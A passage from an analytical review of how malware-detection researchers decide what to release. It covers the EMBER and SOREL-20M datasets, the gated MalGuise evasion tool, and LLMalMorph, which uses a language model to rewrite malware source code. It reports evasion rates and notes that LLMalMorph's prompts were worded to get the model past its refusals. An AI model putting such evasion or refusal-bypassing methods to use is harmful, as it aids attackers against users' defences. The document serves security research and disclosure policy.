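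Anderson and Roth acknowledged that this choice limited what others could study. Researchers cannot compute new features from a table of old ones, or use the table to train a model that reads a file's raw bytes. Anderson and Roth had the original files and trained such a model. It caught 92.2% of malware at a false alarm rate below 0.1%, slightly less than the 93% their feature-based detector caught. Readers who wanted to repeat that comparison had to find the files themselves.

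SOREL-20M partly removes this limit. Its malware files are complete except for the changes that disarm them, so researchers can extract new features from them or study their code. But Harang and Rudd withheld the harmless files because of intellectual property concerns. A team testing a new feature can therefore measure how much malware it catches, but needs its own harmless files to measure false alarms. Harang and Rudd accept that withholding the files hinders direct comparison. Disarming the malware also rules out dynamic analysis, which records what a file does when it runs.

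An attacker gets less from EMBER than from SOREL-20M. EMBER's measurements contain no code to copy, and nobody can turn them back into a working program. Its fingerprints help locate the original programs, but only for someone who already has access to a malware collection. With SOREL-20M, an attacker can read the code of almost ten million malicious programs and might get some of them working again.

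Whole files permit more research, including research on evasion. Harang and Rudd criticized EMBER partly because features alone make it difficult to produce real files that fool a detector. Both defenders and attackers can use such files. Disarming also limits this use, because a researcher who alters a disarmed file cannot run it to check that it still works.

### The publishers' answer on misuse

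Sophos AI conceded in its announcement that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the samples or build attack tools out of them, but it gave several reasons for thinking that the release would add little to what attackers could already do. ReversingLabs argued for sharing data in its own statement and did not discuss misuse. In the trade press, SecurityWeek's *Sophos, ReversingLabs Release 20 Million Sample Dataset for Malware Research* repeated Sophos's reasons without outside comment.

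Sophos AI's first reason was that restoring a sample would take "knowledge, skill, and time". It did not say how much, and neither the announcement nor the paper reports testing this. Sophos AI also said disarming was meant to prevent "accidental execution", which it does well. A student who opens the wrong file will not infect the university's network, one of the dangers that had worried Anderson and Roth. Disarming prevents deliberate misuse only by people who lack the skill to repair a file. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the attackers who matter are those who could restore a sample but could not get working malware elsewhere. There may be few of them, depending on how easy working malware is to get.

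Sophos AI's second reason was that attackers had easier, faster and cheaper sources. The evidence for this is good. Two years before the release, Anderson and Roth had written that malware-sharing sites passed malicious files around "generously". By 2025, according to Joyce and colleagues, one public collection held 41.7 million files, more than four times as many as SOREL-20M. *MalDICT* (2023) explains that the collection's operators grant logins to malware analysts. SOREL-20M has no such check, but its files are disabled, while anyone who obtains a login to the other collection receives working malware. SOREL-20M does add organisation, since its tags let a user quickly pick out all the ransomware, for example. This saves researchers a great deal of labour and would save an attacker some too, although a criminal who needs one working program gains little from millions that will not run.

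The files' age was the third reason. ReversingLabs and Sophos had collected them between January 2017 and April 2019, so the newest was about 20 months old on release. Much malware takes orders from a server that its operators control, and Sophos AI expected those servers to have disappeared. It gave no figures to support this, and the argument does not cover every kind of malware. A virus that copies itself into other programs may need no server, and the collection has a tag for such viruses. Sophos AI had also conceded that an attacker might learn from the code, and age offers little protection against that, because programming techniques can still be reused after a server shuts down. Age also reduces the benefit to defenders. Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 partly because the latest large dataset with both malicious and harmless files was six years old and lacked newer kinds of malware.

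Sophos AI also expected antivirus companies to recognise the vast majority of the samples, and it published fingerprints so that they could add any they had missed. A later study, *MalDICT*, provides a partial check. It obtained VirusTotal scan reports for 7,294,655 of SOREL-20M's malicious files, or about 74%, so antivirus products had had the chance to examine most of them. The count does not show how many products flagged each file, and a file without a report might still be detected. The published fingerprints would not help against a sample that an attacker had restored and then changed.

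Finally, Sophos AI appealed to a consensus in the security industry that the responsible release of attack tools makes everyone safer. The disputes in the previous section suggest that this consensus is weaker than Sophos AI implied. The comparison is also loose, because defenders can run a public attack tool against their own network to find weak points but cannot do that with a disarmed sample.

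The strongest of these arguments is that attackers can get malware from other sources, and it would hold even if disarming the samples stopped nobody. The argument is hard to confirm from experience, because an attacker who restored a sample would have no reason to report it, and investigators who found the malware in use could not easily tell where the attacker got it.

### The trained detectors

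In its reasons for the release, Sophos AI discusses the samples but says little about the ten trained detectors that came with them. A detector works as soon as someone downloads it, however old the malware it learned from. An attacker can privately test malware variants on it and examine its internal settings, which a commercial product would normally hide.

The detectors probably added little to the risk, though for reasons that Sophos AI did not give. They were baselines for other researchers to build on and used the standard EMBER features. Anderson and Roth had already released a detector of this general kind in 2018. The main benefit for defenders was convenience. Training one type of baseline took about 175 gigabytes of memory, which may be more than a small research group has. The finished models let such a group compare its own detector with a common standard.

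The danger also depends on whether variants that fool a public detector also fool the products people use. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used several existing programs to produce variants of real malware. Programs aimed at EMBER's 2018 detector evaded it very often, but they were much less successful against commercial antivirus products, especially the leading ones. Some other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. An attacker therefore can't rely on a public detector to predict whether a variant will evade a leading product, though it may be more useful against weaker ones. The same study found EMBER2024's detector much harder to evade, so an old public detector can also be a poor guide to a newer one.

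### How later datasets handled the choice

Other datasets soon followed Sophos in disarming their samples. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) released 3,095 disarmed malicious files whose families human experts had identified. It took these identifications from reports by security companies, which published only the files' fingerprints to avoid spreading live malware. The reports covered 4,369 samples, but the researchers left out those that were not Windows programs and could not obtain many others, so the withholding of files shrank even this small dataset. *MalDICT* disarmed the Windows programs in its collection of nearly 5.5 million malicious files and left the working originals behind the login described above.

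Other researchers restricted access instead. Anyone can download the measurements in BODMAS, a dataset with 57,293 malicious files, but its makers share the malware only on request and forbid recipients to pass it on. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reports these terms, and its study design uses only the measurements. Vieira and colleagues likewise worked from extracted features when they tested on SOREL-20M. Much of the benefit of sharing may therefore come from this extracted data, which carries the least risk, although neither study covers researchers who need whole files.

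A third option is to release records of what malware does without distributing the malware itself. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) repeats an earlier study whose researchers had published cleaned records of the requests that 330,000 malware samples made to the operating system. These records give a sequence model the ordered data it needs, which disarmed files cannot supply because they do not run. They also let other scientists check the original result without handling malware. Like EMBER, they are limited to what the original researchers recorded.

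Like EMBER, its successor EMBER2024 came without the original files. Joyce and colleagues had learned from correspondence with teachers that schools and universities used the first EMBER, from high school to graduate level. This supports Anderson and Roth's early caution about inexperienced users.

Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025) took the opposite view in *RawMal-TF* and openly released raw malware files sorted by type and family. They argued that ready-made features tie researchers to someone else's earlier choices, and that only the files themselves allow dynamic analysis, detailed study of the code and research on evasion. They had gathered the malware from public sources, so Sophos AI's argument about easier sources applies to their release too. However, the files are live, so the release lacks SOREL-20M's protection against accidents and relies on users to handle the malware safely.

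Košťál and Jureček used that collection for their 2026 dataset of 77,943 malware variants made to evade detection. They wanted to help defenders train detectors that are harder to fool, and they knew of no other large collection of such files. Their main result is that most of the malware EMBER's 2018 detector had originally caught, 98.35% in one part of the dataset and 92.20% in the other, had a variant that the detector classified as harmless. Across the whole dataset, the detector missed 72,450 variants, but it had also missed many of the originals. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether the variants still work, so these figures measure evasion of one ageing detector, not the amount of usable malware.

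The files and their descriptions are public, and the paper does not mention disarming the files or checking who downloads them. Sophos AI's reasons fit this release less well than they fit SOREL-20M, because these new variants had not been circulating for years and an attacker could not have found them elsewhere, although the original malware was already public. Antivirus companies have had a chance to see some of the variants, since the researchers scanned files through VirusTotal.

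One of the programs that produced the variants is not public. Its developers gave Košťál and Jureček access on request, and it produced 24,253 of the published files, nearly a third. The developers still control who can use the program, but anyone can now download these files.

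## MalGuise: sharing attack code only with verified academics

Some researchers share attack code only with people who pass a check, a practice known as gated access. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with MalGuise, a program that alters Windows malware until a detector classifies it as harmless. Their paper, *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, is public, but they limited the code to "verified academic researchers".

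### What the study tested

Ling and colleagues tested whether trained Windows malware detectors can withstand an attacker who has no access to their training data or settings. The attacker knows that the detector examines files without running them, and roughly what kind of information it uses, but can only submit files and read the answers. Each answer includes the detector's score in the easier version of the test, but only the verdict, malicious or harmless, in the harder version.

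The study tested MalGuise against three research detectors. MalConv reads a file's raw bytes. Magic uses a map of the possible paths through a program's instructions, and MalGraph combines such maps with a record of which functions call each other. The table shows how often MalGuise made each detector miss malware it had previously caught, when the attacker could see only the detector's verdicts. The test set contained 10,000 malicious files.

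| Detector | Evasion at a 1% false alarm rate | Evasion at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | 96.84% | 96.49% |
| Magic | 99.27% | 99.07% |
| MalConv | 31.41% | 88.02% |
| MalConv, after tuning the attack | 95.18% | 99.77% |

Against MalGraph and Magic, seeing the detector's scores as well raised MalGuise's success rates by little more than one percentage point at most, so a company would gain little by hiding the scores. MalConv resisted the attack fairly well at the looser setting until Ling and colleagues tuned MalGuise using what had worked in earlier attempts. MalConv was much easier to evade at the stricter setting, where the threshold is higher and an attacker does not have to lower a file's score as far.

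Ling and colleagues also tested 1,000 malicious files against five commercial antivirus products. Evasion rates ranged from 11.29% for Kaspersky's product to 74.97% for Microsoft's, the latter with the tuned attack.

An evasive file is useful to an attacker only if it still works. To check whether the files still worked, Ling and colleagues took a tenth of the variants that had evaded the research detectors, ran them in a sandbox and compared their requests to the operating system with those of the originals. More than 91% behaved the same way. Together, the two results suggest that MalGuise turned about nine in ten detected files into working malware that the research detectors missed. The check did not cover the variants that evaded the antivirus products, so the evasion rates for those products may include broken files.

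Retraining the three detectors on MalGuise's own variants helped only partly, and the attack still evaded them 51% to 83% of the time. A separate filter, designed with full knowledge of how MalGuise works, caught about 68% of the variants but also flagged 2.95% of harmless files, far too many for a commercial product. Defenders therefore had no easy fix when the paper appeared, which by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning is a reason for caution about releasing the code.

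### The authors' defence and its precedents

Ling and colleagues defend the research by arguing that attackers have a motive to evade trained detectors, that earlier studies had already examined such attacks, and that exposing weaknesses should lead to stronger detectors. They expect MalGuise to help security teams, antivirus companies testing products in development, and independent test laboratories such as AV-TEST. They also acknowledge ethical concerns and present the limit on sharing as a compromise. They cite three studies of Android malware as precedent for this limit.

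The earliest is *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019). They attacked a well-known Android malware detector and a version of it hardened against evasion. They produced an evasive variant of every malicious app that their program could process without an error, usually in less than two minutes. Other researchers could ask for access to a private repository containing the code and data.

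Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used more than 30,000 apps to test detectors that rely on a map of an app's functions (*Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection*). They reported attack success rates above 90% when they altered only the detectors' measurements, and up to 100% when they altered the apps. The third study, *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2023), is the closest to MalGuise. Its attacker knows nothing about the detector's features, settings or training data and learns by submitting apps. It shares an author, Shouling Ji, with the MalGuise paper, so it is not a fully independent precedent.

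These precedents show that the rule was already familiar in the field. They are not evidence that it keeps code away from attackers.

### Who passes the check

The MalGuise paper's ethics statement does not define "verified". In practice, the people who made the material usually check applicants themselves. In a typical procedure, faculty members who want Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious Android apps, write from a university email address, and students must ask their adviser to write for them. Applicants give their name, affiliation and homepage, and the maintainers may ignore anyone whose identity they cannot confirm. The *Access Conditions* for AndroZoo, a large collection of Android apps, require a faculty member or someone else in a permanent position to commit to the terms.

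Such checks verify applicants' identities, but applicants could still misuse what they receive. The more than 150 institutions on Drebin's list of recipients include the Netherlands Forensic Institute and China's National University of Defense Technology, and these two may well want malware for different purposes. An attacker could also take over a university email account. Still, applicants have to give up their anonymity, and often a senior colleague has to vouch for them, which is probably enough to deter a criminal looking for a ready-made tool.

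The academics-only rule fits poorly with the reasons Ling and colleagues give for their work, because their intended users include antivirus companies and test laboratories, which cannot get the code. For example, MalGuise evaded ClamAV, Cisco's open-source antivirus program, about 32% of the time, but Cisco's developers cannot get the code because they are not academics. Independent researchers are also excluded.

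One practical argument for the narrow rule is that university posts are fairly easy to confirm, while "security company" can also describe a business that sells tools for breaking into computers. An antivirus company can still read the paper and work with a university that has the code, but this takes time, and a small company may have no academic partner.

Other researchers share restricted material with companies. Drebin's maintainers ask company applicants for a letter on official letterhead that explains why they want the data and promises not to pass it on. Microsoft and Symantec are among the recipients. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, requires a university or security company email address, a stated purpose, and a promise not to redistribute the files. Ling and colleagues could have set similar conditions for antivirus makers.

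### Whether others can check the results

Gated access also makes results harder to verify. Pierazzi and colleagues themselves complained that they could not properly re-evaluate an earlier Android attack because its code was unavailable and the paper left out necessary details. Sharing code on request allows more verification than complete secrecy, provided the authors answer requests.

At least one outside team has obtained MalGuise's official code from its developers. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, first repeated part of the original study. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against the MalConv model that the developers supplied, using the team's own malware collection, which is consistent with the published result. The replication confirms the finding for one of the three research detectors but does not cover the antivirus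 results.

The team then tested MalGuise against AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up as malware changes over time, and the average success rate fell to 13%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to AdvDA being less sensitive by design to the changes MalGuise introduces. Their result limits the original paper's claim that the attack works regardless of the detector's design. They could not have obtained this result without the code.

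Li and colleagues also used MalGuise to build a defence. Retraining AdvDA on recent malware that MalGuise had altered cut the attack's success rate to about 5% and reduced the detector's ability to catch ordinary malware by no more than four percentage points. A more extensive form of retraining cut the success rate to about 3% but reduced ordinary detection by 32 to 44 points. Neither form protected against a different kind of attack, which succeeded every time. The first form, which was more useful, required variants generated by MalGuise, so an antivirus company that cannot obtain the program would have to rebuild it first.

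One successful request is little evidence of how many people apply or are turned away. More is known about access to Tesseract, a tool that some of the researchers behind the first precedent helped build for testing malware detectors under realistic conditions. It is not an attack tool, but from August 2019 to January 2024 anyone requesting it had to fill in a form. In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) count more than 102 universities, 10 companies and 6 research centres that gained access before the developers made it public. The form did not prevent wide use, although the count cannot include people who saw the form and gave up.

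Public code doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier review of 744 papers on AI in security published between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with artifacts. The reviewers got 46% of those to run, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested reproduced the published results. Code that its authors maintain and explain to a few recipients may be more useful than unmaintained public code.

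Sharing code only with verified academics works only as long as someone is available to check requests. The Android Malware Genome, created around 2011, was for years the main well-labelled collection of Android malware that researchers could easily get. By December 2015 its makers had stopped sharing it for lack of resources, according to Wei, Li and colleagues. Researchers who restrict their code this way could avoid the problem by handing the checking to an institution or by setting a date to review the restriction.

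### Leaks, and what the paper already reveals

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *q* of leaking the code, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 1%, an invented figure, the chance is about 10% for 10 recipients and 63% for 100. By this reasoning, a gate that admits as many institutions as Tesseract's did protects attack code much less than one that admits a handful. This is probably the best argument for keeping companies out, though limiting the total number of recipients would do the same without excluding companies altogether.

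Terms of use can reduce the risk. AndroZoo, for example, gives each user a personal key and forbids redistribution without its consent. Such terms discourage careless sharing and make it easier to hold someone responsible, but they cannot retrieve a leaked copy. It is only mildly reassuring that no leak of gated malware-evasion code is widely known, because private sharing would leave little public trace.

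A skilled programmer could rebuild much of MalGuise without leaked code, because the paper describes the method in detail, including outlines of its main procedures, its default settings and the names of the software libraries it uses. Sharing the code only with verified academics therefore mainly stops people who could run MalGuise but could not build it, and it will stop fewer of them as coding tools improve.

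If Ling and colleagues had left more detail out of the paper, the restriction on code would have been more effective, but reviewers would have had less to judge the claims by, and antivirus companies would have lost their only source of information about the attack. The published detail informs people who can't get the code, which partly makes up for excluding industry but also weakens the restriction.

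### What later studies chose

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adopted a similar rule in a study of Gmail's malware detection. Its researchers withheld their attack code to keep criminals from using it, and invited universities to request it. They got the Gmail team's permission before testing the live system, then worked with Google on a fix. They report that none of their attacks still works against Gmail, and they published the code for the defence. The academics-only rule did less harm here because the company that most needed the results already had them. Working with the vendor in this way is harder for a weakness like the one MalGuise exploits, which affects products from several companies and has no simple fix.

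*ALIBI* (2026), which tests malware analysers built on language models, is stricter than MalGuise. It provides no attack code or malware samples and describes its attacks only in general terms. This is meant to let defenders test their own systems without putting a working tool into circulation. However, defenders would have to design those tests themselves and could not be sure they had reproduced the same attack.

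*Whetstones* (2026), a study measuring how malware and a detector adapt to each other, avoids the problem of choosing recipients by releasing only part of its code. The researchers published the whole defensive side but only a general description of the attacking program. They were also preparing a public version of that program without the parts that would make it a weapon, such as those that let an operator control an infected machine. These parts would be missing from the code, so changing the settings could not restore them. To show how strong the full program is without releasing it, the researchers ran it against commercial security products. Outsiders could repeat the measurements without applying for access, but they would have to trust the results from the full program, and a capable attacker could still try to write the missing parts.

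## LLMalMorph: releasing the tool but not the malware it made

The Whetstones researchers withheld parts of their attacking program. In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) published their program but withheld the malware it produced. LLMalMorph uses a language model to rewrite existing malware's source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build a program. Most of the team worked at Purdue University or Cisco, and Cisco funded the research.

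### Ten programs and 618 variants

Akil and colleagues tested whether an off-the-shelf language model, with no extra training, could produce malware variants that antivirus products detect less often. Language models at the time struggled to write complete malware from a description. Rewriting avoids much of that difficulty because it starts from a working program. The team took the source code of ten Windows malware programs from public collections, ranging from a 230-line virus to a ransomware program of about 8,000 lines. A publicly downloadable language model rewrote parts of each program, and a person fixed the errors that kept the new version from building. This produced 618 variants.

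A team member with experience of evasive malware made the repairs, which took 13.67 hours in total, or about 80 seconds per variant. The team thinks an attacker would need to know the programming language, Windows and some encryption libraries to do the same work. An attacker also needs source code, which is harder to find than finished malware. Malware authors have their own, and others can use code that has leaked or that its authors published.

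The experiment produced fewer than 618 independent results. The team made six series of variants from each program, one for each kind of rewriting. Each variant kept the earlier changes in its series and added one more, so a single change that confused detectors could also lower the results for every later variant.

### What a 10% reduction means

The team submitted each variant to VirusTotal three times and averaged the share of antivirus engines that flagged it. Of the 618 variants, 449 (about 73%) had a lower detection rate than the original program, counting any drop, however small.

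The revised *LLMalMorph* (2025), dated October, reports average reductions in detection of 31% for one simple program and 10 to 15% for three more complex ones. These figures could be relative reductions or percentage points. If 50 of 70 engines flag a file, the detection rate is 71.4%. A relative reduction of 10% would leave 45 engines flagging it, while a reduction of ten percentage points would lower the rate to 61.4%, or 43 engines.

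Akil and colleagues describe their figures as relative to each program's original rate, but they subtracted one rate from the other, so the figures are percentage points. For the simple program, the average rate fell from 72.0% to 40.7%, a drop of 31 points, or 43% in relative terms. With 70 engines, that would be a drop from about 50 engines to about 28. The table gives both measures for seven of the ten programs.

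| Program | Original rate | Average for variants | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple virus | 72.0% | 40.7% | 31.3 | 43% |
| General crimeware | 73.6% | 63.2% | 10.5 | 14% |
| Payment-card thief | 83.0% | 72.2% | 10.8 | 13% |
| Remote-control program | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 | 15% |
| RansomWar (ransomware) | 65.7% | 50.3% | 15.5 | 24% |
| Conti (ransomware) | 65.3% | 63.7% | 1.6 | 2% |
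| Babuk (ransomware) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 1.4 | 2% |

For Conti and Babuk, detection fell by an average of about one engine in 70. An eighth program, which steals stored information, also showed almost no change on average. Some individual variants were detected much less often than the averages suggest. At least three variants of the simple virus had detection rates below 30%, and a variant of RansomWar had a rate of 28.7%, which means about 20 of 70 engines would still flag it.

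The team repeated the scans on a second service, Hybrid Analysis, where average rates fell by 8 to 13 points for four programs. These results are less reliable because the service sometimes skipped its antivirus scan and scored a file by other methods, which distorted several averages.

The team described its results more boldly in the later version of the paper. In the July 2025 abstract, it concluded that rewriting could reduce detection "to some extent". By October, it had written that the variants "can effectively evade antivirus engines". The scan results had not changed and fit the earlier wording better.

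### The 91% result

Akil and colleagues also tried three trained detectors, each set to a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Two of them, including MalConv, flagged none of the ten original programs, so they could not be used to measure evasion. MalGraph, one of the detectors from the MalGuise study, flagged four.

In the published best case of 91%, MalGraph missed 10 of the 11 variants made from Babuk with one kind of rewriting. Four programs and six kinds of rewriting gave 24 such groups, and MalGraph caught every variant in 15 of them. Across all 24, it missed 54 of 276 variants, or about 20%.

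MalGuise had evaded MalGraph far more often, but it could query the detector and adjust its changes, while LLMalMorph did not target MalGraph at all. LLMalMorph's results therefore show how much a detector may miss when someone rewrites malware without knowing anything about the detector. They are little evidence of what a language model could achieve with feedback.

### Whether the variants still worked

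Rewritten malware can be harder to detect because it no longer works. To check for this, the team ran variants in a sandbox, recorded their requests to the operating system and compared these with the original program's requests. A variant passed if it reproduced at least 96% of the original requests in the same order, even if it also made others. The team chose 96% after reading detailed sandbox reports on a selection of variants, because below that level behaviour often began to differ from the original's.

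LLMalMorph reports pass rates only for variants whose detection rate had fallen. Among those that VirusTotal detected less often, the pass rate ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for another ransomware program. The paper emphasises four programs for which at least 66% of these variants passed; for the other six, between 20% and 56% did. The published percentages imply that about 230 of the 449 less-detected variants passed, roughly half of them and a little over a third of all 618 variants. MalGuise's variants had passed a similar check far more often.

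The two headline results should therefore be read separately. The 91% figure includes every variant that MalGraph missed, whether or not it worked. Only 30% of Babuk's less-detected variants on VirusTotal passed the sandbox check. With Conti, the language model changed functions that the malware depended on, which lowered detection but often altered behaviour too.

The check can also be wrong. A variant that passes may not work on a victim's computer, which differs from the sandbox, and a working variant would fail the check if it reached the same result through different requests.

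### What scanning services cannot show

Most people rely on one antivirus product. If the number of engines that flag a file falls from 50 to 43 out of 70, only customers of the seven products that no longer flag it lose protection, and the harm depends on how many people use those products. An average over all engines doesn't account for how widely each one is used.

The engines on VirusTotal also differ from the products that people install. According to VirusTotal's documentation, antivirus companies very often adjust their engines for the service, for example by making them more sensitive or adding signatures still in testing. An engine there may flag a file that the same company's commercial product would miss.

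Conversely, an antivirus product that watches behaviour might still stop a variant that its scanner missed, because rewriting changes the code but is meant to preserve the behaviour. Akil and colleagues acknowledge that the engines they tested rely mainly on signatures and on examining files without running them. Desktop products may also watch what a program does after it starts, and may include a firewall that limits its spread. VirusTotal (2007) objected to people using its results to compare antivirus products, partly because its engines are command-line versions.

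Full products need separate tests. A researcher due to speak at Black Hat in 2025 trained a small language model to evade Microsoft Defender, and it succeeded about 8% of the time, according to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* (2025). *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) has since reported evasion rates of around 90% against two commercial products, though it tested only one type of program.

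Variety in the code does not guarantee evasion either. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) measured how much malicious code differs when a commercial language model writes it repeatedly. The versions differed widely, yet one fixed signature caught all of them because some parts stayed the same every time. However, the researchers had all the versions when they looked for that signature. An antivirus company would first need to obtain a few examples, and by then some victims might already be infected.

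The LLMalMorph results suggest that any one variant poses a modest danger and the process of generating them a somewhat larger one. An attacker needs only one variant that the intended victim's security product misses, and can produce many and discard the broken ones to find it. The team needed little time for repairs, so this is practical for someone who can program. But the attacker would have to test against that product, and testing on VirusTotal is risky because the service forwards missed malware to antivirus companies. The experiments do not measure how often criminals work this way. Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tried to count.

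### What the team released

In the October revision, Akil and colleagues say they released the program's code, the exact prompts (written instructions) they gave the language model, and the original malware, which was already public. They withheld all the generated variants. They describe this as a way to support reproducibility while minimising misuse.

The code was public for months before the team explained the release. The July version of the paper already linked to the code, but its main text did not discuss ethics.

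The release carries a disclaimer, a notice on handling malware, and a rule against producing or distributing malicious programs that can run. This rule is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the release, because other scientists would have to break it to repeat the main experiment, whose antivirus scans and sandbox check require finished programs. Attackers would ignore the rule, but it does make the team's wishes clear and might give a hosting service grounds to act against someone who openly shares new malware made with the tool.

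The dataset from Košťál and Jureček is almost the opposite: its variants are public, but the one program behind them is restricted. Its users get fixed files that antivirus companies can learn to recognise, whereas LLMalMorph lets users make files that nobody has seen.

### Reproducibility and the objection to it

The case for releasing the code and prompts is that readers need them to check the study. A language model's output can change a great deal with the wording of its prompt, so a general description would not be enough to repeat the experiment. If another team wrote its own prompts and got a lower evasion rate, nobody could tell whether the original result was wrong or the new prompts were worse. The code also shows what the program did on its own and what a person had to repair, which helps readers judge how much skill an attacker would need.

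An obvious objection is that withholding the variants achieves little if anyone can make new ones. The team released the tool, the instructions and the malware to use them on, and the language model is free to download. Only the repair work is missing, and that took the team less than 14 hours for all 618 variants.

A second run would not produce the same files, though, because the model's output is partly random. A scientist who wants to confirm that 449 variants had lower detection rates needs those variants, or at least their scan reports. Testing new variants can show whether the method works in general, but it cannot confirm the original count. An attacker does not need the original files and may prefer new ones, since the team had already submitted the originals to VirusTotal. Withholding the variants therefore limits verification but does little to hinder a capable attacker.

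Withholding the variants does protect against less capable attackers. Publishing them would have given people who cannot program about 230 malicious programs that apparently work and are detected less often. With only the tool, such people would have to get the code running, repair the model's mistakes and check the results. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the release mainly helps those who can do this work but would not have built the tool themselves. An experienced malware author could probably have built something similar, since LLMalMorph is a set of instructions and supporting code around a public model.

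The published prompts raise a separate concern. Language models sometimes refuse to work on malware, and the team worded the prompts so that the model would comply. They therefore save an attacker some trial and error with the model's safeguards as well as with the rewriting. The team could have described the prompts in the paper and shared the exact wording on request, which would have made the experiment harder to repeat but kept the wording from casual users.

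A tool can also become more dangerous after its release, while a fixed collection of malware usually becomes less so as antivirus companies add signatures. LLMalMorph works with any language model, and its published results come from one that is now several generations old. A newer model might make fewer mistakes and break fewer programs, so the modest results from 2025 don't show how risky the same code is today. However, a newer model may also refuse more requests, and a skilled attacker who has one needs LLMalMorph less.

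### How much the release added

Akil and colleagues made one comparison that helps in judging the marginal risk. They ran MalGuise on the four programs that MalGraph had flagged and submitted the resulting variants to VirusTotal. LLMalMorph's variants had a lower average detection rate than MalGuise's for three of the programs, by 3.8 points on average, and a rate 1.6 points higher for the fourth.

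On this evidence, LLMalMorph adds little evasion beyond an existing attack. But the comparison sets dozens of LLMalMorph variants for each program against a single MalGuise variant, which was made to evade MalGraph rather than VirusTotal's engines. Most attackers also cannot simply download MalGuise, because its developers share the code only with verified academics. For a criminal without that access, the open release of LLMalMorph may add more than the small difference in detection rates suggests. If such a person could get MalGuise, it would have one advantage over LLMalMorph, which is that it works on finished malware and does not need source code.

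The benefit to defenders is easier to trace. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced LLMalMorph's approach with a smaller language model, applied it to Android malware, and used the rewritten code to test detectors that sort malicious apps into families. One type of detector was 94.7% accurate on ordinary test files but only 34% accurate on 100 rewritten apps that it had not seen in any form.

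Tran and colleagues then used a language model to generate training examples by altering the parts of each app that mattered most to the detector. The best version raised accuracy on the rewritten apps by ten points to 44%, so the retrained detector still got more than half of them wrong. The test was also small, and naming the wrong family is a less serious mistake than calling malware harmless. But the training examples came from a different language model than the attack did, so the improvement was not limited to patterns particular to one model.

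Their work supports both sides of the argument over the release. It shows that outsiders can repeat the process with another model and another kind of malware, which was the objection to the release, but also that defenders can learn from the tool. The team never built or ran a malicious app, because the detector needed only a numerical description of the altered code. The main defensive use of LLMalMorph so far has therefore not required the withheld malware or any other working samples. Their work also does not prove that the release had to be open to everyone, since a university team would probably have passed a check on academic applicants.

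Tran and colleagues released their own code and prompts. They argue that attackers already have the technique, and that withholding it from defenders would only widen the attackers' advantage. They cite LLMalMorph as part of the evidence that the technique is already public. Their argument again raises the cumulative problem with marginal risk, but it is stronger than it would be for a new attack, because they rewrote code for training and did not try to produce malware that runs.

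Other researchers doubt that defenders need realistic variants. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) argues that studies of evasive malware have measured success by how many detectors the variants fool and largely neglected whether the variants help to train better detectors. LLMalMorph has the same gap. Akil and colleagues measured detection, behaviour and repair time, but did not retrain a detector on the 618 variants and test it on new malware.

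Rullo proposes generating only the numbers that a detector would compute from malware. These numbers can't be run, so researchers don't have to check in a sandbox whether they still do harm. In Rullo's experiments, training on them improved detection of new variants from families with only a few known examples. The approach carries less risk than sharing a rewriting tool, but researchers can't use it to test whether a language model can turn real malware into versions that antivirus products miss, which is what Akil and colleagues set out to learn.

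A similar compromise for LLMalMorph would be to release EMBER-style features extracted from the 618 variants, along with the scan report for each one. Others could then check the results and train detectors on the features without giving attackers any code to run.

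## Detectors built on language models: what their authors publish and withhold

Defenders examine malware with the same kind of language model that LLMalMorph used to rewrite it. VirusTotal has a tool that summarises suspicious code in plain English, and Microsoft's security software offers AI analysis of files. Researchers who build or attack such systems also have to decide what to release. The sensitive material is often text, such as a prompt or a few misleading sentences, which is easy to copy.

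### How a language model judges a program

People who check a compiled program for malware rarely have its source code. They use a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate, readable code from the machine instructions. The reconstruction loses information, and two decompilers can produce quite different versions of the same program. An expert then reads the result, which is slow. A language model can do the first reading and pass doubtful cases to a person.

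Most programs are too long to give to a language model whole, so ordinary software first collects a selection of evidence. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes a system in which this evidence includes the file's headers, readable text and digital signature, and the operating-system functions the program uses. The software can also add recovered code and a record of what the program did in a sandbox. The model then labels the program benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown and gives a short reason. Its instructions distinguish what a program can do from what it has done, since a program that can open a network connection may never have opened one.

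The detectors described earlier mostly produce a score. A written explanation gives staff something to check, but it may not reflect how the model actually reached its label. Choi tested an alternative in which the model only lists separate claims about the program, and a fixed formula turns them into a verdict:

score = Σ (weight for the kind of claim × multiplier for its severity).

Signs that a program is harmless have negative weights, and a higher total gives a more serious label. Anyone can see how much each claim contributed and recalculate the verdict under a different formula, even after a provider has withdrawn the model. This transparency reduced accuracy. In Choi's tests of six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, asking directly for a verdict was more accurate every time, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points.

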